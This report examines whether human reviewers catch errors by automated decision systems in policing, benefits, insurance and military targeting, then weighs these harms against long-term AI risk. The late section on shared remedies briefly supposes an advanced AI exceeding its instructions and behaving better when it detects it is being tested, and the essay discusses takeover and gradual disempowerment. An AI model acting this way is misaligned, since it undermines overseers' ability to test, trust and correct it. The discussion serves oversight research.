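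Regulators could find out more without a new law. The GDPR already lets them demand any information they need from an organisation, including how many refusals its software issued, how many people objected, and how often a human changed the result.

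## What the cases share, and whether human reviewers correct machines

In most of the cases so far, a person had the power to stop the software's mistake, but someone outside the process had to expose it. The table compares the systems. An asterisk marks entries that rest on disputed allegations or anonymous accounts.

| System | Human role | Time per decision | Usual harmful error | Chance to object before the harm | Who exposed the fault | What changed |
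|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police face recognition, US | Detective picks a candidate, judge signs the warrant | Not reported | False match to an innocent person | Rarely | Arrested people and their lawyers | Detroit tightened its rules; some places banned the tool |
| VioGén, Spain | Officer can raise the risk level | Not reported | Danger rated too low | Only for women who know their rating | Journalists, a bereaved family and an outside auditor | Ministry abolished the "negligible" level |
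| MiDAS, Michigan | None in most findings | None in most findings | False finding of fraud | On paper, but many never saw the notice | Lawyers, journalists and federal officials | Agency stopped automatic findings and reversed 70% |
| nH Predict, UnitedHealth | Doctor issues each denial | Not reported | Coverage ended too soon* | Yes, but few patients appeal | Journalists and patients' lawyers | Medicare told insurers to reassess patients before ending coverage |
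| PxDx, Cigna | Doctor signs batches of denials | 1.2 seconds on average* | Valid claim refused* | No | Journalists | Lawsuit pending |
| WISeR, Medicare | Clinician confirms each refusal | No minimum | Needed care refused or delayed* | Doctor can resubmit but not appeal | Hospitals, a senator and a digital rights group | Medicare's agency confronted four contractors |
| Lavender, Israel | Officer approves each target | About 20 seconds* | Civilian marked as a militant* | No | Intelligence officers who spoke to journalists | No known change |
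| Maven, Minab strike | Analysts, reviewers and a commander | Not reported | School listed as a military site | No | Journalists and UN investigators | Palantir added checking tools |

Some critics outside the Israeli military also dispute the 20-second figure for Lavender. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite a Washington Post investigation to argue that reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. They think the strikes reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. The checks could still have been brief, since a commander who accepts more doubt may also accept shorter checks.

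### Common causes

Software can produce cases much faster than institutions hire people to check them. If the caseload grows a hundredfold and the staff doesn't, reviewers have a hundredth of the time for each case, even if no manager tells them to hurry.

Giving reviewers more time does little good if they see only the evidence that led to the software's error. The detective in Robert Dillon's case waited more than seven months after getting the match to request a warrant, but he relied on a lineup that tested the same resemblance as the software. Many of Michigan's investigators used the same averaged wages as MiDAS, and everyone who reviewed the Minab target apparently relied on the same outdated record.

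Some reviewers also had reasons not to disagree. naviHealth's staff allegedly risked discipline if patients stayed longer than predicted, and an Israeli officer said he and his colleagues lowered Lavender's threshold on days without enough targets. There is less evidence of such pressure in the other cases.

Most of these institutions also learn little from their errors. If few people appeal, a manager who counts reversals would conclude that the system almost never makes mistakes. MiDAS was worse because it treated a claimant's failure to respond as fraud. VioGén is a partial exception, since police often hear about a second attack and can compare it with the woman's risk rating.

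### Differences that matter

The cases differ in which mistake is irreversible. An army planning a strike cannot undo an attack on the wrong target, so waiting for more evidence is often safer. Waiting can be dangerous with VioGén, where the irreversible mistake is failing to act.

Secrecy affects who can find an error. A patient gets a letter when her insurer denies care, and her lawyer can compare it with other patients' letters. People on Lavender's list got no notice, so the public learned about the program only when insiders disclosed it. The Minab strike was also secret in advance, but outsiders could examine satellite images and missile fragments afterwards.

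Whether errors get corrected may depend most on whether the operator gains from them. An insurer saves money on a wrong denial if the patient doesn't appeal, and Michigan's penalty fund grew while MiDAS was making false findings. Police gain much less from arresting the wrong man, because the culprit is still free, though the arrest may improve a detective's record. Better information may be enough to make an operator correct errors that hurt it, but someone else has to check for errors it profits from.

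### Evidence that reviewers miss errors

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents, including 23 passed or proposed laws. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some emphasised that officials could depart from the software's advice, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that most research gave little reason to expect any of these approaches to work.

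Much of his evidence concerns police and courts. Police in London who checked matches from live face recognition judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often disagreed with software recommendations to release defendants before trial, typically to detain more people. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. So reviewers can fail by agreeing with the software too often or by disagreeing in the wrong cases.

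*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed more than 100 experiments comparing people working with AI against each working alone. On average, the combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, a unit that lets researchers combine results from different tasks. The combinations did better than either alone when the human was the stronger of the two, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

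Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a review in *AutoAnalysis* of experiments with generative AI, which produces text or images. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Even so, they found the same pattern as the old review in an almost entirely different set of studies.

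These averages don't show that institutions should remove their reviewers. Suppose software refuses 100 claims, ten of them wrongly. A doctor reverses four of the wrong refusals but also six of the correct ones. The share of correct decisions falls from 90% to 88%, so the software is less accurate with her review than without it. But her review also reduces the number of wrongly refused patients from ten to six, while the insurer pays for six treatments it didn't owe.

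That may be a good trade-off for the patients. It is possible because the doctor reviews only refusals and so can't add new ones. The American judges could overrule the software in either direction, and many used that power to detain people it would have released. Laws that require a clinician only for denials avoid this problem, as did the VioGén rule that let officers raise a risk level but not lower it.

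### Reviewers who caught errors

The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them software that scored each case from 1 to 20, but a technical fault made it show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

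The call workers did use the software, investigating 58% of high-risk cases before they had it and 71% afterwards. But they didn't follow it blindly. Among cases shown with a score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Among the families investigated, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. The call workers had evidently noticed real signs of danger that the displayed score didn't reflect.

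The workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. The county required a supervisor's approval to drop a case that the software marked for mandatory investigation. Workers investigated 66% of all such cases, and 57% of those that the correct score would not have marked. Some of these families may have needed an investigation for other reasons.

De-Arteaga and colleagues give two likely reasons for the workers' success. The workers could hear the call and open the county's original records, which were correct even when the score was wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions before they had the software. If the second reason matters, review may get worse as experienced staff retire. The study can't separate these causes. Also, most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones.

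*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, reports that the first randomised field trial of a decision aid for judges, with a sample of 1,891, found no effect. The review presents this as a reason to worry less about automation bias. But the trial would also have found no effect if judges had ignored the software altogether, and that wouldn't show that they could recognise its mistakes.

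Experiments may also exaggerate automation bias by testing people unlike real reviewers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their usual work found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none. This is encouraging for reviewers who have time to do their usual work, but less relevant to a doctor who spends a second on each claim.

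### Experiments on military identification

Both rejecting a machine's correct output and relying on its errors have contributed to deaths in war. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues. In 2003, errors by the Patriot missile's automated identification system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, say that an established practice of relying on the automated settings made it easier for those accidents to happen.

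The two researchers tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simple version of the task. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They gave an answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

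In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the easier trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

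The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of trials) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6%). This is sensible, but it means that a false belief about what the software checks can mislead even careful officers, as may have happened with Maven.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would be a serious fault. This figure is doubtful because the paper counts people as following advice only if they changed their answer, and the number of trials is about what one would expect if it included those in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

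The experiment doesn't show that military training caused the cadets' better results. They were better at the task in practice rounds, they volunteered, and they took part three years after the public did. No lives depended on the answers. Even on easier images where the cadets could see the correct answer for themselves, a wrong suggestion misled them about one time in twelve.

### Experiments on discrimination

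Reviewers may be even less reliable when the fault is unfairness. In a 2024 study for the European Commission, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times. Some worked without AI, some used an AI that ignored sex and nationality, and others used one that favoured men and Germans.

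The professionals followed the biased AI as often as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The fair AI reduced bias by sex but not by nationality, partly because people adjusted its advice to suit their own preferences. Participants said in interviews that they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness.

Participants may have followed the biased AI to earn more, rather than out of automation bias. The researchers paid them according to how well their chosen applicants performed, and the biased AI was somewhat more accurate, at about 91% compared with 85% for the fair one. This incentive makes the study more relevant to insurers and employers, whose staff also work for an organisation that may gain from an unfair decision.

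*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found a modest benefit from human review in recruiting. On a scale where higher scores mean fairer treatment of men and women, the AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699. Recruiters who picked from those recommendations scored 0.791, and recruiters who searched by themselves scored 0.813. The recruiters removed much of the AI's extra bias, but starting from its list still made their choices slightly less fair than searching by themselves.

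### What makes review work

Having reviewers make a preliminary judgment before they see the software's answer is the measure with the most direct experimental support. Green cites experiments from 2019 and 2021 in which prompts of this kind helped. The aircraft experiments can't confirm this, because everyone in them answered before getting advice.

Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the software's recommendation takes time, because they have to read the file. An insurer could require this for a random one in twenty cases and compare the results with those from the other cases. If doctors deny 60% of claims when they judge first and 90% of similar claims when they see the recommendation first, the recommendation is probably swaying them.

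Reviewers also need evidence that the software didn't produce. The Allegheny workers had such evidence, but no experiment has isolated its effect there. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task, which is consistent with the need for separate evidence. They describe this finding as exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

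Explanations from the software are a less certain remedy. Green reported in 2021 that they did not help people use predictions better, and sometimes made people trust wrong advice more. The 2026 review found that AI improved people's performance more when it gave explanations. These results are compatible, because if an AI is usually right, explanations that persuade people to follow it will improve their average performance, even if they also follow it when it is wrong.

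The standard way to measure automation bias in experiments is to plant errors, and an employer could do the same. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people missed more errors when software was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. None of the studies described here tested whether planting errors during ordinary work improves later decisions.

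The method requires cases with a known answer. An insurer can insert a claim with an obviously wrong diagnosis code, but a test of fairness is harder to design. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the correct outcome may be in dispute, for example when a developer and an employer have different ideas of fair hiring, which makes it difficult to prove that the software improperly influenced a reviewer.

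These studies give less support for minimum review times and published override rates. The aircraft experiments allowed either 7 or 10 seconds, but they also varied how much of the aircraft was visible, so they can't isolate the effect of time.

Override and agreement rates alone don't show whether reviewers are right. Green also warns that officials can point to frequent overrides to defend software they should have fixed or abandoned. Institutions should therefore also publish the share of planted errors that reviewers catch and the share of correct results they change. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, which would help them learn from errors they now never hear about.

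Training probably helps, but Green reports that automation bias persists even among people who have had training and explicit instructions to check the software's output.

### Matching the safeguard to the fault

Human review is best suited to errors visible in a single file. An officer can notice that a suspect is eight inches taller than the man in the video, and a doctor can notice the wrong diagnosis code on a claim. Review is much less useful when the file itself is wrong, as it was for the school in Minab.

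An appeal is useful when only the affected person knows the relevant facts. In Michigan, a reviewer could not tell from quarterly wages which weeks a claimant had worked, but the claimant could explain this if she heard about the accusation in time.

Audits can find faults in decisions that look reasonable one at a time. In one Michigan file, a person seemed to have hidden $400 a week. An audit of thousands of files would have shown that the accusations clustered among people who had started or lost a job partway through a quarter.

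Where a wrong decision can't be undone, a prohibition is often the only reliable safeguard. It can cover just part of a system's use, as Detroit's rule on warrants does. An army could similarly forbid attacks on a person identified only by a score. Such rules prevent some correct arrests and strikes, but they don't depend on a tired reviewer noticing a mistake.

Banning automated decisions is a poor solution when failing to act can also kill people. Without VioGén, officers would have to judge the danger alone, and they might miss more of it. A better rule would forbid police to withdraw protection solely because of a low score.

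Green would decide these questions before an agency starts using the software. The agency would have to show that the software suits the decision, and that any human review it relies on has worked in tests. The public would then have to approve the agency's case. He would leave decisions mainly to software if they need little discretion and the software has proved trustworthy, and entirely to people if they need a lot of discretion and the software hasn't proved trustworthy. He would ban some uses, such as police face recognition.

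Green's proposal puts responsibility on the people who choose the system instead of the clerk or officer who uses it. After Detroit's first known wrongful arrest from face recognition, the companies behind the software and the city's police chief all blamed the investigators. Under the proposal, the chief would have had to defend the software in public before anyone used it.

His proposal is harder to apply to armies, which can't publish their targets or the details of how they find them. They could still publish their rules for approving strikes, such as how many independent sources an officer needs. A parliamentary committee with access to secret records could then plant errors in the target list and see how many the officers catch.

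## How these harms compare with long-term risks from AI

Many AI researchers worry less about wrongful arrests and denied claims than about the possibility that more capable future AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, which they often call existential risk. People who work on one problem sometimes complain that the other gets too much of the limited money, expertise and legislators' time.

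### The two side by side

| | Present harms from automated decisions | Long-term risk from AI |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | From 16 known wrongful arrests to tens of thousands of false fraud findings | Everyone alive, and later generations |
| Severity | From an unpaid bill to death | Extinction or permanent loss of control |
| Probability | Certain, because the harms are happening | Unknown, and experts disagree widely |
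| Reversibility | Agencies can refund money, but nobody can undo a death or a night in jail | None |
| Evidence | Court records, official reviews, journalists' reports and disputed allegations | Arguments, expert opinion and tests of current systems |
| Who bears the harm | Often people with little power, such as benefit claimants and elderly patients | Everyone |
| Feedback from errors | Available if somebody checks | Perhaps from smaller failures, but none after the final one |

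The strike on the school in Minab killed many children, so present harms are not always milder than long-term ones. The two differ more in the evidence available. Michigan's agency could re-examine its fraud findings and count those it could not support, but there are no past cases of advanced AI destroying a civilisation from which to estimate that risk.

Estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe are opinions. In one survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction at 5%, according to *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one expert thought the biggest risk was that people dismiss catastrophe as impossible, while another thought unethical companies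 were a more pressing danger than "evil AI".

Experts also disagree about the next few years. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three of 24 AI risks that worried them most for 2025–2030. Only 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use, the category closest to rubber-stamping, ranked eighth by this measure but twentieth when experts rated severity.

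### The case for present harms

Work on present harms has produced visible results. Michigan reversed about 44,000 fraud findings after its staff reviewed them, and Detroit police now need better evidence before they request a warrant. Researchers who work on extinction risk, however, may never know whether they prevented a catastrophe or achieved nothing.

Another argument is based on justice and doesn't depend on how much good the money does. A state that has falsely accused a woman of fraud owes her a correction, even if the same money could help more people elsewhere or reduce future dangers.

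The people harmed today often have little influence over what governments treat as urgent. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* repeats a charge that wealthy people in the global North who stress existential risk are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". The charge is unfair to those who work on both present and future harms, but it is a good reason to ask who sets the priorities.

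### The case for long-term risk

Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from existing, so even a small chance of it could matter more than many wrongful insurance denials. People not yet born can't appeal, sue or vote, so they have even less power than a nursing home patient.

The stronger argument is that there may be no second chance after a failure. In the cases described earlier, institutions changed their rules after they had harmed people. Nobody can learn from a mistake this way if it kills everyone or leaves people unable to change course, so the work to prevent such a mistake has to be done before the evidence is complete.

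A 2023 editorial in the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a possible catastrophe is, the lower the probability at which it deserves attention. People follow this principle when they insure a house that will almost certainly never burn down.

The principle needs a limit, though, because otherwise anybody could invent a disaster with enough victims to take priority over every real person in need. Supporters of work on long-term risk have to show that the danger is more than conceivable and that the work would reduce it.

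### What the ranking depends on

Suppose spending $100 million on checking insurers' denials would save 1,000 lives. Spending it on AI safety research might instead lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that would prevent 8,000 deaths on average, but only eight if the research lowered the chance by one in a billion.

All these figures are invented, and nobody knows which of the two reductions is closer to the truth. The choice also depends on values. If future generations count and will include 1,000 times as many people as are alive today, even the smaller reduction is worth about 8,000 lives. Someone who wants good evidence that a programme works would still check the denials, while someone who wants to save the most lives on average, however uncertain the estimate, might fund the research.

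This disagreement is about how to act under uncertainty, and more facts about wrongful arrests won't settle it. It matters less when a remedy is cheap. Telling people in a refusal letter that software decided their case costs almost nothing, so no plausible estimate of extinction risk would justify omitting this notice.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Britain's House of Lords has said that fears of AI threatening human existence are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. Critics of the AI industry often go further and say that talk of extinction is already a distraction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this claim into steps. For the claim to hold, such talk must have effects, such as more hype and investment or more influence for technology executives, and those effects must draw attention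 from present harms.

Each step is open to doubt. For instance, the release of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. According to the same analysis, talk of extinction could still distract people if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't yet exist, and explicitly plays down present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 members of the public in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present risks such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so the groups' texts differed mainly in content.

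In the three studies, participants rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. In two of them, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants still thought more likely than catastrophe. In the first study, reading about extinction made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing present harm.

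One result supported the critics. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The third and largest study found no such drop.

The experiments are good evidence against the simple claim that frightening people about the future makes them care less about the present. But participants could rate both dangers highly, whereas a foundation has to divide a limited budget between them. Participants also read only a few headlines, which is very different from years of news coverage. Hoes was suitably cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the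 expense of alertness to present problems".

In a November 2025 study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last overall.

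The researchers work for advocacy and campaign organisations and want the public to demand regulation that would also reduce existential risk, so one might not expect them to advise talking about jobs and children instead. They slightly overstate the result in their summary by calling existential risk the weakest theme in every demographic group, when it ranked fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

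If warnings of extinction persuade so few people to act, they are unlikely to be crowding out public concern about other AI issues. But the result offers little encouragement to campaigners against wrongful arrests or insurance denials, because the study didn't test messages about either, and inequality, probably the closest theme it did test, was also among the less persuasive.

### Money, staff and legislative time

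*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the Zurich experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The evidence on these is limited, and much of it dates from 2023, when leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority.

Some funders of work on present harms gave more after the talk of extinction. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. In November ten American foundations announced plans to spend more than $200 million on present harms. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so these figures rule out only an immediate collapse in funding. They also don't show whether the groups would have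 received more without the talk of extinction.

In 2023, some government initiatives gave more attention to AI's present harms than others. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international bodies were better placed to deal with present harms.

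Legislatures can evidently pass laws on both present harms and long-term risks. California has a statute on the most advanced AI models and a rule that a clinician must decide insurance denials. No study seems to have counted the staff or hours governments devote to each. A useful study would compare agencies that took on long-term risks with similar agencies that didn't, to see whether doing so slowed work on present harms.

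### How ordinary delegation could become a long-term risk

The two concerns may also be connected. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from an accumulative one. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

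Her example is set in 2040. Fake content has destroyed trust in information, surveillance has weakened democracy, automation has eliminated many jobs, and household devices are easy to hack. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

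Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is much more closely connected, citing the rapid spread of COVID-19. The pandemic shows how fast a crisis can spread, but societies recovered from it, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Another objection is that such a complicated process is impossible to predict. She proposes monitoring for warning signs and critical thresholds, but leaves locating those thresholds to later research.

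*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over their institutions without a collapse or an AI that plots against them. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. A government needs taxpayers, officials who apply the law with some discretion, and soldiers and police who could refuse an order. If AI does their work, the government has less reason to care what citizens want. States that live off oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and already show a milder form of the problem.

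Competition makes this hard to stop, because a company or army that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't. Companies that profit from AI can also use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which weakens the institutions that might restrain them. Elections and oversight boards might survive but have less and less effect, and people could eventually lose the ability to change course.

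Some of the earlier cases look like small steps in this direction. Michigan removed its staff from most fraud findings, and Israeli officers reportedly approved targets in seconds. Kulveit and colleagues expect that reviewing AI may come to require more AI. Palantir added software after the Minab strike to check what its targeting software had missed.

But in each case people at the top remained in control. They set Michigan's penalties and Lavender's threshold, and Michigan's agency could switch off its automatic findings. These cases show software giving some people more power over others, and they are better evidence that junior officials are losing their discretion than that humanity is losing control to machines.

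Delegation is not harmful in itself, either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI language models, argues that deferring to a model disempowers someone only if it distorts, for example, their picture of reality or their value judgments. By that standard, a police officer who accepts a correct risk score has not been disempowered. Counting automated decisions is therefore a poor way to measure the danger. It would be more useful to record whether anyone could still notice and reverse a bad decision.

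Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks people would notice, organise and resist, which could slow the process, reverse it or lead to serious social conflict. The earlier cases partly support him, since lawyers, journalists and federal officials got Michigan to stop, and several states restricted insurers.

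However, that resistance often relied on people inside the system. Intelligence officers told journalists about Lavender, and an adviser at Michigan's agency recommended abolishing its questionnaire rules. A fully automated process would have fewer such witnesses. This makes the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe credible, although it doesn't show that the mechanism would lead to a permanent loss of control.

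*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present systems could also make other catastrophes more likely. An outdated target record led to a strike on a school in Minab. A similar mistake between two nuclear powers could start a much larger war, and weapons that attack without approval of each target would leave less time to prevent that war.

### Remedies that serve both

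Audits, incident reports and tests of human control could help with both present harms and long-term risks. Planting errors in the recommendations of an insurer's software could show whether its doctors approve whatever the software recommends. The same kind of test could show whether engineers who supervise a powerful AI system would notice it exceeding its instructions. A public record of incidents would let companies learn from each other's mistakes before repeating them on a larger scale.

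These methods may work less well for more capable systems. If a system can do work that no auditor understands, auditors may have no independent answer to compare with its output. The system might also behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

Individual appeals mainly help with present harms. They can reveal a faulty rule that affects thousands of people, but they come after the decision, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe. Research into making advanced AI pursue the aims its developers intend mainly addresses long-term risks. It would have done little in Michigan, where the software applied bad rules as written.

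Such research may not be enough even for long-term risk. Kulveit and colleagues say it would not prevent gradual disempowerment, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan that would. Kasirzadeh proposes central control over the most advanced AI, as with nuclear weapons, alongside a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find. An insurance regulator that measured wrongful denials could join such a network at little extra cost. Remedies like this, which address both present harms and long-term risks, are a good place to start because they are useful even if no catastrophe occurs.

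### What the 2026 measures on advanced AI give individuals

In July 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, which regulates developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models and takes effect in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says that developers must publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and that Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of these models. The audits are yearly and start in 2028 for large developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

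The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives no rights to someone whom software has wrongly refused or accused. Under the act, a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, so one patient's denied claim is far below the threshold. Individuals can't sue under the law. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

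The law's protection for whistleblowers would have been its most useful part in the earlier cases, where insiders exposed several of the faults. But according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, it covers people who report violations of this law, so it adds nothing for an insurance employee who reports that a program is refusing valid claims. Some of the information the law generates is also exempt from public records requests, which will make it harder for outsiders to check the audits.

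Federal measures offer individuals nothing more. President Trump's order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, aims to promote innovation and strengthen cyber defences. It led to a voluntary framework for government review of advanced models. The framework was still confidential in September, when a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

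Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord that the Associated Press described as a promise to police themselves. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. None of its reported terms would let people find out that software had decided their case, or ask a human to review it.
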